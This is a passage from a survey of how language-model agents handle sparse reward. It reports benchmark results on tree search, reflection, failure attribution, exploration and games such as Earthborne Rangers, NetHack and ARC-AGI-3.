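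Zhang and colleagues compared SPIRAL with ReAct and LATS on two sets of tasks. Each method attempted only the tasks that a single chain of thought had failed to solve. The table shows the share of all tasks solved after this second attempt.

| Model | Tasks | ReAct | LATS | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Daily-life tools | 61.6% | 67.4% | 83.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Hugging Face tools | 79.5% | 85.7% | 92.2% |
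| Phi 4 | Daily-life tools | 86.7% | 87.8% | 96.2% |
| Phi 4 | Hugging Face tools | 92.8% | 95.0% | 99.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Daily-life tools | 94.8% | 96.5% | 99.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Hugging Face tools | 97.6% | 98.9% | 99.8% |

SPIRAL did best in every comparison, but its lead was large only with Llama 4 Maverick, the weakest of the three models on these tasks. An agent in normal use also wouldn't know which of its first attempts had failed.

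The step-by-step score helped more on some tasks than on others. With Llama 4 Maverick on the Hugging Face tasks, SPIRAL solved 93.0% when it attempted every task. Giving every step the same reward cut this to 74.4%, and removing the Simulator cut it to 55.3%. On the daily-life tasks, SPIRAL solved 83.3% and an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search solved 80.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. Most of the gain on those tasks therefore came from the search itself.

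The Critic's rating is also a local score, so the original objection still applies. If the Critic rated door L highest, SPIRAL would start with L too. It would change course only if the Critic detected the dead end after the search had gone through the door.

Splitting a task into subgoals is another way to give a search a signal it can reach. Kumar, Khatri and Karande (2026), in *Think Hierarchically, Act Optimally*, had Llama 3.1 8B divide ALFWorld goals into subgoals and then search for the actions to achieve each one. This also makes the search much smaller. With 10 actions available at each step, a 12-step plan has $10^{12}$ possible sequences, but three four-step subgoals searched separately have only $3 \times 10^4$ in total.

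On 100 goals, ReAct succeeded 19% of the time, subgoals without search 24%, search without subgoals 28%, and both together 65%. Combining subgoals and search helped far more than either did alone, which would make sense if search works only when success is a few steps away. The comparison with ReAct isn't quite fair, though, because the search takes trial steps in the game itself. It can look inside a cabinet during a simulation and learn where an object is before making a real move.

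### When the model is its own simulator

An agent without a copy of its environment has to rely on the model's predictions, which can be wrong in ways that more search won't correct. Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026) show this in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* with a text version of the game Frozen Lake. The agent has to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into a hole, and it sees only the square it is standing on. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for falling into a hole, which ends the episode. Every other step earns nothing.

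As with the unseen egg, reasoning can't locate the holes, so after each episode Holt and colleagues' agent has the model write down short facts, such as "(1,0) is a hole". It keeps a fact only if the fact would have improved the model's predictions for the episode just finished. In later episodes, the model uses these facts to simulate a few steps ahead. It estimates the value of an action from the predicted reward $r'$ and the estimated value $\hat{V}$ of the predicted next situation $o'$:

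$$Q(o_t, a) = r' - \lambda + \gamma \hat{V}(o')$$

The small penalty $\lambda$ discourages extra steps, and $\gamma$, set just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less.

On a 4 × 4 grid where each square off the safe path had a 90% chance of being a hole, searching deeper did not help without the facts.

| Agent | Tokens per action | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 450 | −50.0 |
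| Tree-of-thought, one step deep | 515 | −52.3 |
| Tree-of-thought, five steps deep | 4,945 | −51.3 |
| ReAct with learned facts | 1,162 | 2.3 |
| Two-step lookahead with learned facts | 3,999 | 8.0 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the facts. The further gain from lookahead is small compared with the uncertainty in these figures, each of which comes from three runs. In one recorded example, ReAct played 83 episodes without reaching the goal and kept walking into the same holes. The agent with facts and lookahead fell into four different holes and then reached the goal on its fifth attempt by the shortest route.

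In ALFWorld, the agents played each of 134 games repeatedly for 300 steps. The agent with facts and lookahead completed a game 10.4 times on average, ReAct with facts 8.5 times and plain ReAct 5.0 times. But plain ReAct completed every game at least once, while the lookahead agent completed only 91.8% of them and used about 23 times as many tokens. So lookahead made the agent faster at games it could solve but didn't help it solve more games.

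Each of these methods depends on some source of simulated futures, and the source determines where it can work.

| Method | Where the simulated futures come from | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| RAP | The model predicts each next state | A model that predicts the environment well |
| LATS | The agent tries real actions | An environment that the harness can reset |
| FLARE | Known rules or a simulator | A simulator, and a model that can rank whole futures |
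| SPIRAL | The model predicts what each tool returns | Good predictions, and a Critic that recognises useful steps |
| Fact-augmented lookahead | The model predicts, using facts from earlier episodes | Repeated attempts in the same environment |

An agent on a live shopping site often has none of these.

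## Can a model with fixed weights work out which of its actions mattered?

An agent that can't simulate the future may still be able to learn from what it has already done. During an episode, it can record which parts of the task it has finished. After a failed episode, it can write down what went wrong and read that before the next attempt.

### Marking progress during an episode

In the egg run, the first nine actions earned no reward. During such a stretch, a ReAct agent can write thoughts that divide the goal into subgoals and tick them off, as the agent with the knife did. Ticking off a subgoal works a bit like a small reward, because it marks the last few actions as useful and moves the agent on to the next part. But the model generates these rewards itself, and the environment doesn't check them.

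*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes a failed ALFWorld run in which the agent had to examine a mug with a desklamp. Desk 1 held both, and the agent took the mug. It then wrote that it had to find a desklamp, and tried to go to desk 1, where it already was. The game replied "Nothing happens", so the agent went to desk 2, which had no lamp. It wrote that it had found the lamp there and tried twice to use it. A more common error in the paper's failed runs was that the agent thought it was holding an object it had never picked up, and acted on that belief for many steps.

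Even rare false marks do a lot of damage over a long task. Take the toy task from the start of this report, with 10 actions at each of 20 steps and only one correct sequence, and suppose the agent has to supply the step-by-step signal itself. At each step it tries the actions in random order and keeps the first one it approves. It always approves the correct action, but it also approves each wrong one with probability $f$. It keeps the correct action only if it rejects every wrong one it happens to try before it, so the chance of getting a step right is

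$$p = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}(1-f)^k = \frac{1-(1-f)^{10}}{10f}$$

If $f$ is 1%, the agent gets each step right 96% of the time and all 20 steps right 41% of the time. If $f$ is 5%, it completes the sequence only about once in 80 attempts. That is still far better than one in $10^{20}$, so a rough signal is useful, but the agent needs some way to detect when it has misjudged a step.

Some environments give the agent more feedback than others. *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks on which agents work for 12 hours or more, and each gives feedback the agent can use to improve within the run. In ALFWorld and WebShop, the agent mostly has to judge its own progress until the episode ends.

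### Writing down why an attempt failed

Shinn and colleagues' method, Reflexion, carries lessons from one attempt at a task to the next:

1. An Actor attempts the task. In ALFWorld, this is a ReAct agent.
2. An Evaluator scores the finished trajectory. It can be the environment's own success signal, a simple rule or a language model.
3. If the attempt failed, a Self-Reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections. It writes a short text about what went wrong and what to do instead.
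4. The harness adds this text to the agent's memory, which holds at most one to three reflections.
5. The harness resets the environment, and the Actor tries again with the reflections in its prompt.

The third step is credit assignment by reading. Shinn and colleagues hope the model will notice that one action led to two later mistakes and write down which action it should have taken.

In ALFWorld, the Evaluator was a rule that stopped the attempt if the agent took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action and getting the same response. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the agent with reflections completed 130 of the 134 games. The same ReAct agent with the same fresh starts but no reflections stopped improving after six or seven attempts and ended about 22 percentage points behind. This comparison matters because a fresh start alone sometimes succeeds.

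In the lamp run, the model's reflection misdiagnosed the failure but still helped. The model wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On its second attempt, the agent went straight to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and succeeded. The order had not been the problem, since this attempt also took the mug first. The real mistake was leaving desk 1 on the first attempt. The reflection helped because it also recorded where the lamp was.

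Some of Reflexion's gain on ALFWorld comes from memory alone. Shinn and colleagues report that it can help the agent spot an early mistake or search a room thoroughly over several attempts. Only spotting the mistake requires credit assignment. For the search, the agent just has to remember where things are, which works because the reset puts every object back in the same place.

A test on questions from HotpotQA gives better evidence that the written lesson itself matters. The agent used chain-of-thought prompting with the relevant Wikipedia passages, and received feedback after each attempt on whether its answer was right. Retrying alone never fixed a question the agent had first got wrong. Putting the failed attempt in the prompt helped, and adding a reflection on it raised accuracy by a further 8 points.

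Reflection also needs a reliable way to tell whether the attempt succeeded. Shinn and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 50 hard Rust programming problems, where the model could write its own tests for its code.

| Set-up | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Each gap is only four problems, so these figures are weak evidence on their own. Still, it is plausible that the model made harmful edits because, without tests, it couldn't tell whether its program already worked. Bad tests also hurt performance. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, only 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, another Python set, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, 3 points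 below the score from a single attempt.

### Why it failed in the shop

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 100 shopping tasks in WebShop and stopped after four rounds of attempts, because the agent was doing no better than ReAct alone and its reflections weren't useful.

"Reflexion: Language Agents with Verbal Reinforcement Learning" attributes the method's failure on WebShop, a simulated online shop, to the amount of exploration the task requires. In ALFWorld, the observations show the available actions, so an agent that has looked in the wrong place can choose another. In WebShop, the agent has to come up with a better search query, and the search engine handles ambiguous wording badly. Wikipedia searches need less precise queries, which the paper suggests is why the method worked on HotpotQA.

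The reward may also be part of the problem, although they didn't test this. A partial score doesn't show which requirement the agent missed, so an agent that changes the wrong thing on its next attempt may get the same score or a lower one and learn very little.

### Finding the step that went wrong

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how often a model can find the mistake that caused a failure by reading the record of it. They used Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems. In each system, several language-model agents take turns on a question, with one browsing the web, for example, and another reading files.

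They define the decisive error as follows. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if trajectory $\tau$ ends in failure and 0 if it ends in success. Let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same trajectory with the mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later actions adjusted to match. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success:

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

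If an agent puts the egg down cold and then searches drawers until time runs out, $t^*$ is the step where it put the egg down. The definition assumes that everything after step $t$ is corrected too, so fixing a trivial early slip would also turn failure into success. People therefore had to judge which mistakes were serious. Three experts spent 84 hours on the 184 failures, were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

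Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the cause of the failure in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or by repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the error. The table gives the results when the model did not know the correct answer to the original question, as is usual when an agent reviews its own work. The short logs have at most 10 steps and the long ones have 5 to 130.

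| Method | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |

On the short logs, every method was worse than guessing at finding the step. Access to the correct answer raised the step-by-step method's accuracy to 25.5%. The best average accuracies across all conditions were 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

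GPT-4o did somewhat better when it read the log in two passes, first naming the agent at fault from the whole log and then checking only that agent's steps. On the long logs, this raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3%, but it used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once. The early reasoning models did not help much either. OpenAI's o1 reached 13.8% at best and DeepSeek-R1 6.9%.

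These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models read long texts much better and would probably score higher, but they would still face the ambiguity that made the experts disagree.

An agent may not need to find the exact step to write a useful reflection, either. On the long logs, a model that read the whole log at once guessed within five steps of the error 43.1% of the time. That might be close enough, since "you went wrong around the time you left desk 1" would have been a better lesson than the one the lamp agent wrote.

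An agent that gets another attempt can also test its diagnosis. If it blames the wrong step, it will probably fail again after the environment resets, and can then blame something else. The Frozen Lake agent in the previous section went further by keeping a fact only if it would have improved the model's predictions. The models in the Who&When tests had one reading and no second attempt, so their task was harder than Reflexion's in this respect.

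### Practising a board game

The fullest test of learning through notes is EBR-bench, from the research institute Epoch AI. A model repeatedly plays Earthborne Rangers, a board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch chose the game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and because it consists almost entirely of cards and rewards both long-term strategy and careful play on each turn. The test covers the first five in-game days, which take an experienced person two to four hours. The player has to discover what the 21 objectives are.

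The model works in a simple ReAct harness with the rulebook, a card database, a map and a directory for notes. A single run produces far more text than fits in the model's context, so the harness regularly replaces the history with a summary, a step Epoch calls compaction. Only the notes reliably preserve specific lessons after compaction. The model is told that only its last few playthroughs count and that it can use the others to experiment.

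Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below the 20 objectives of an experienced human player, though they probably beat many beginners on the first playthrough. They outscored models from a year earlier because they started higher, not because they learned faster.

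One weakness was the handling of fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty, so a player who avoids fatigue gets more turns.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |

This makes it hard to blame the failures on sparse reward alone. Cards leave the deck as soon as fatigue occurs, so the models had a frequent, visible sign that something was going wrong. They still tended to chase objectives recklessly instead of first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that cause fatigue.

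The models also tried few strategies. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. Epoch sorts the possible decks into 32 broad types, and each model it tested used a single type for between half and all of its practice playthroughs. The older Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Gemini ended practice playthroughs 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted. An agent that hardly varies its deck can't find out how much the deck matters, however carefully it writes up each game.

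### Measuring the learning

A high score on the tenth playthrough doesn't show learning if the model would have scored as high on the second. Epoch AI therefore began comparing two kinds of run in late July, according to its *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. In one, the model gets ten playthroughs, and in the other it gets only two and is told to score as high as possible immediately. Each run's score is the better of its last two playthroughs, and the learning score is the difference between the two runs' scores.

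Generality Labs, an auditing organisation that Epoch had hired, reviewed the first version of the benchmark in July. It praised the game but thought the set-up weakened the test of learning by preventing models from showing what they could do. Agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy and left contradictions in them. The auditors wanted Epoch to force agents to reorganise their notes regularly, warn them before each compaction and give them many more playthroughs. They also suggested runs without notes or compaction, to isolate what those contribute.

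Epoch agreed that notes and compaction summaries are the only plausible ways for a model to learn in this set-up, and argues that the two-playthrough runs come close to the last suggestion. It had tried 18 playthroughs but dropped them because they cost a lot and changed little. It refused to force note-keeping or give warnings because it wants to measure whether a model can manage its own notes. That is a fair choice for predicting how an agent behaves with little help, but a flat score is therefore not evidence that the model *can't* learn from notes. Epoch concedes that the benchmark probably doesn't measure the upper limit of this ability.

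Epoch also recruited 15 people from its staff's personal and professional networks and paid them 30 dollars an hour, with bonuses for high scores. They had up to ten playthroughs in a text interface like the one the models used. Two dropped out, and the best of the remaining 13 completed all 21 objectives.

GPT-6 Astra then overtook most of them. According to an October report listed on Epoch AI's page of work by the researcher Benjamin Ou, Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. It relied on one overpowered card that let it bypass much of the fatigue and travel. The best human player had also exploited this card, but earlier models had played it without discovering how much it could do. Working out that this card mattered more than anything else in the deck is, in a way, credit assignment. Epoch has since banned the card because it wants to measure all-round learning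 rather than whether a model can find one trick. The ban made no significant difference to several other leading models.

Learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero at the time of the audit, but they had risen by October. In one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Opus 5.5 isn't on that list, so its gain may not have held up in other settings.

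The comparison with people is rough because nobody can play the game for the first time twice. Epoch instead measures human learning as the difference between a person's first two playthroughs and their last two. It acknowledges that this may exaggerate human learning, since people knew the early games didn't count, although it saw nobody treat them as throwaways.

Some of what Fable 5.2 carries from one game to the next may be the ordinary record of earlier play, so its notes may not account for all the gains. Epoch found that only the Claude Fable models benefit significantly from a longer history before compaction. Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower, or about two and a half objectives, when the harness compacted its history at 250,000 tokens.

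### Notes in place of a weight update

Notes work fastest when the lesson is a fact. After one failed run, the lamp agent recorded where the lamp was and used that note in the next run. Reinforcement learning usually needs many episodes, but it doesn't have to identify the decisive step in any one of them, because useful actions appear more often in successful runs. Averaging over many cases also helped in Who&When, where all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often responsible for failures in the long logs, despite getting so many individual cases wrong. A model that wrote its lessons from a hundred failures at once might therefore do better than one that reflects on each failure separately.

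Skills are harder to write down. Epoch gave the July models a guide with all the tactical and strategic advice that one experienced player could think of. With it, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives and remained well below expert level. A later guide, which recommended a specific deck and gave explicit steps, helped more. So besides writing poor notes, the models struggled to apply good advice unless it came as instructions. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has nobody to write those instructions.

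Notes can also leave out something the model later needs. The model has to decide what to write before it knows what will matter, which is the credit assignment problem again.

Finally, unlike a weight update, a lesson in text doesn't carry over to a copy of the agent that starts without the notes. Because the text is separate from the weights, a bad lesson is also easier to remove. A person who knew that the lamp agent had blamed the wrong thing could delete that sentence and keep the one about desk 1.

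## How do these agents fare when reward is rare and must be found?

When reward comes only at the end of a task, language models mostly reach it by using prior knowledge to look first where a thing usually is.

If an egg is in one of 36 places, as in the kitchen game, an agent that searches them in random order without repeats checks 18.5 places on average. If the right place is among the model's first three guesses 80% of the time, the agent checks about 2 places in those games and about 20 in the others, for an average of 5.6. But if the egg is in the last place the model would think of, the agent checks all 36, which is worse than searching at random.

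This kind of search works only when the agent knows what it is looking for and the environment resembles something the model knows. Agents do much worse when either condition is missing.

### Exploring without a task

Ye, Shi and colleagues tested exploration on its own in *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026). They put agents into three text environments with no task, told them to find out as much as they could, and gave them up to 100 steps. The environments were ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a crafting game with hidden recipes. For each one they listed $M$ checkpoints, such as places an agent can reach, important objects and things it can operate. The score is the share of checkpoints $c_i$ that turn up in the exploration trajectory $\tau$:

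$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[c_i \in \tau]$$

Each explorer then summarised what it had found, and a separate small model, Qwen3-4B, used the summary to attempt real tasks. Because the second model was always the same, any difference in its success came from the quality of the exploration. The figures below are averages over the three environments.

| Explorer | Checkpoints found | Change in the second model's success (points) |
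|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

The small models often stopped early or got stuck in loops, and their summaries made the second model slightly worse. GPT-4.1 stopped on ALFWorld after about 25 of its 100 steps and found half the checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.5 used 62 steps and found 97%. Poor exploration is therefore not a fixed property of language models, although only one model in this study explored thoroughly.

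Reinforcement learning on completed tasks made the small models worse at exploring. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's success on ALFWorld from 54.4% to 94.4%, but the model then explored for 12 steps, down from 37 before training. When Ye and colleagues moved objects around, changed what some actions require and added distracting objects, the trained model's success fell substantially, which suggests it had learned where things are in ALFWorld more than how to find them.

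Ye and colleagues think ReAct is weak here because its agents choose every action with the goal in mind and never set aside steps to learn how the environment works. But just prompting the small models to explore first didn't help. Qwen2.5-7B solved 54.4% of ALFWorld tasks with plain ReAct and 54.1% with an exploration phase first. On TextCraft, it solved 15.4% and 14.3%, respectively.

### When the text itself is unfamiliar

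Some environments are hard because the model has rarely seen text in their format. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2025) measures this unfamiliarity with perplexity, roughly the number of options a model is effectively choosing between at each token. Its Sokoban game, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, shows the board as a grid of symbols with seven possible values per square. Guessing at random among the seven would give a perplexity of 7, but Qwen2.5-1.5B's was 164. On ALFWorld, which uses ordinary English, it was 6, even though the model was choosing from its whole vocabulary.

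Describing the Sokoban board in words and adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals cut perplexity to about 20. With this kind of description, GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model that the researchers did not train, raised its success rate from 45.8% to 55.1%. So part of the apparent failure to explore comes from misreading the board.

They also compared the success rate of one attempt with the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. An agent that tries different things gains a lot from extra attempts, while an agent that repeats itself gains little. GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on Sokoban rose from 45.8% with one attempt to 84.4% with eight. The table shows the results of training Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning on each game.

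| Game | One attempt, before | Eight attempts, before | One attempt, after | Eight attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 16.3% | 47.3% | 25.6% | 34.0% |
| Frozen Lake | 17.2% | 49.2% | 22.1% | 30.7% |
| Sudoku | 1.6% | 11.3% | 0% | 0% |

On Sokoban and Frozen Lake, training slightly improved success on a single attempt, but the other seven attempts then added almost nothing. On ALFWorld and WebShop, whose text was already easy for the model, success rose both for a single attempt and across all eight. This is probably because a model in a familiar environment reaches the reward often enough to learn several ways of getting there, whereas in an unfamiliar one it reinforces the few routes that happened to work. These are very small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large ones.

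### Six games in 2024

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on six games of very different lengths. The agents received the rules, a list of actions and their last 16 observations, and had to name the next action without being prompted to reason. The table gives the best average score among the models that played from text alone.

| Game | What the player does | Typical number of turns | Best score |
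|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows instructions such as "open the yellow door" on a small grid | 10 | 77.6% |
| TextWorld | Searches rooms, cooks a recipe | 100 | 42.1% |
| Baba Is AI | Solves puzzles by changing the rules | 100 | 43.9% |
| MiniHack | Crosses mazes, fights, pushes boulders | 100 | 15.0% |
| Crafter | Gathers resources and survives | 1,000 | 33.1% |
| NetHack | Descends through a dungeon of more than 50 levels | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1.6% |

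Length alone doesn't explain these scores, since agents scored higher on Crafter than on MiniHack even though Crafter is ten times as long. The Crafter prompt lists 22 achievements and agents get credit for each, so 33.1% is about seven of them. A MiniHack episode counts only if the agent finishes, which makes the two percentages hard to compare. Because its achievements are listed, a Crafter agent also knows what to try next.

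Coin Collector, one of the TextWorld games, is the clearest case of a reward that must be found. A coin is somewhere in a 40-room house, and the shortest path to it is 20 steps. Knowing about houses helps little, so the agent has to search the rooms systematically and remember which it has visited. GPT-4o found the coin once in 20 games. Paglieri and colleagues saw agents wander, return to rooms they had already searched and miss whole areas.

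Agents did not always use what they knew. In NetHack, GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly called this very dangerous when asked. Models also left the dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game, although they could explain in a separate conversation why players should not do this. Nobody asks an agent about these dangers while it is choosing a move, but it can raise them itself if it reasons in writing first. This may be part of why the reasoning model o1-preview got the best NetHack score, though it averaged only 1.57%.

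Recent agents search unknown places much better. *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026) includes a game in which an agent plays the same dungeon for five episodes and can remember its rooms, keys, hazards and treasures. In its tests, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code reached the best human player's top score in every trial, after 2.3 episodes on average, while the human needed all five. Averaged over the five episodes, Opus 5 scored 94.1 and the human 67.8. But an agent can find a good route to the treasure and the exit without discovering the rest of the dungeon, so a high score doesn't prove thorough exploration.

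### NetHack since 2024

NetHack combines most of what makes exploration hard. The game generates a new dungeon for each run and reveals the map only as the player explores. Death is permanent, and a winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps. But people have written a great deal about NetHack, so a language model has already learned the rules and many strategies in training.

NetHack points are a poor measure of progress, because people have won with anywhere from a few hundred thousand to several million. Paglieri and colleagues instead used records of human games to estimate how likely a person is to win after reaching a given dungeon level or experience level. An agent's score is the higher of the two estimates. A score of 20% therefore means that about one in five people who got that far went on to win, not that the agent completed a fifth of the game. The best run in their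 2024 tests reached the third dungeon level.

Scores have since risen a lot. In the January 2026 blog post *It's 2026. Can LLMs Play Nethack Yet?*, Kenny (2026) described building a new NetHack harness that lets the model use commands such as "explore automatically" instead of single steps. Its best episode out of 37, with GPT-5.2, reached 12.6%, according to Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *PRO-LONG*. They also report that the best episode on the BALROG leaderboard, by GPT-6 Astra, reached 20.6%.

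Fox and colleagues tested whether an agent could do better by keeping a complete record of its play. Their harness, PRO-LONG, writes every action and observation to a log file, which the agent searches with ordinary programming tools, for example to find every action that changed the score. The agent played five episodes in a row in the same dungeon and kept its log throughout. The researchers compared its best score across the five episodes with that of the same coding agent without the log.

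| Model | Without the log | With the log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 13.5% | 24.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.1% | 11.3% |

In the first episode, with no earlier play to look up, the log helped only modestly. It helped more with repetition, and the best run of five episodes reached 40.8%. Some of that gain must come from replaying the same dungeon, since an agent that died on the fourth level has already found the stairs to it, whereas NetHack normally creates a new dungeon for each game.

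Part of the rise in scores since 2024 is due to how people report them. The 1.57% for o1-preview is an average of five runs, while 20.6% is the best of five runs and 40.8% is the best of ten sequences of five episodes. Even so, no run in 2024 came close to 20.6%.

### Games with no instructions

In NetHack the agent at least knows the aim and has read about the rules. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of abstract reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Unlike NetHack, it has no instructions, rules or stated goals, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and the player has to discover what winning looks like.

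*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games: 25 that anyone can play, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 that the foundation keeps for its competition. Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of squares in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and in some games can click on a square. The prompt includes only a statement that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win, and instructions for replying.

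The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. They avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures, existing games and conventions such as green for "go". To limit luck, they also rejected any level that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, but they were somewhat more lenient with the first level of each game, which serves as a tutorial. Random play solves the first level of one public game once in 355 tries.

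The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If people need $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 1. An agent that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, with level 2 worth twice as much as level 1, and so on. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so an agent that completes only the tutorial, as efficiently as a person, gets 1/21 or about 4.8%.

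ARC Prize's claim that humans score 100% means that some ordinary people can solve each game on first sight, not that a typical person can solve them all. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The winner of a preview competition in August 2025 had scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It used a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. Those were different games, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, simply preferring actions that change the picture worked better than one might expect.

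### Seeing an effect without finding the rule

Two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize read through 160 replays to find out why models did so badly. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* identifies three common ways of failing. The analysts used coding agents to compare each model's reasoning with a written solution for each game, then checked the findings by hand.

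In the most common failure, the model saw what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. One game involves turning a bucket and dipping it in paint to copy a pattern. By the fourth step Opus 4.7 knew which key turned the bucket, and by the sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never connected the two, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong or Breakout, then spent their actions testing rules that didn't apply. This is the misleading guess from the start of this section, on a larger scale. Models that have read about thousands of games will see familiar ones in an unfamiliar grid, but this environment was designed to resemble none of them, so those guesses are always wrong.

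An early success can also strengthen a false theory. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough that the error didn't matter, but the next one required pushing objects and matching shapes. The model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, and acted on it with confidence. GPT-5.5 thought of more possibilities, including correct ones, but didn't commit to any. It noticed that one game worked by mirror images, then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong. (GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the official test, so this description comes from a separate run that asked it to explain itself.)

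### From under 1% to 99.9%

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in the same standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes in its replies. It scored 99.9% in a harness that ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, which also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for each reasoning-effort setting.

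| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The rise from 0.43% to 62.7% was between two models from the same company in the same harness, and their replays differ clearly. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. One note recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for the colours of moving parts. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

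ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually finishes about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected even a successful AI to need far more exploration than a person. The finding fits the earlier failures, in which the models had usually seen the evidence they needed but drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

### What the gap between harnesses implies

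The games, the model and the permitted actions were the same in both harnesses, so the gap of about 37 points comes from what the model could remember. In the standard harness, Astra had to decide after each move what to write down, then rebuild its understanding from its notes. This loses information and wastes tokens. On the combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

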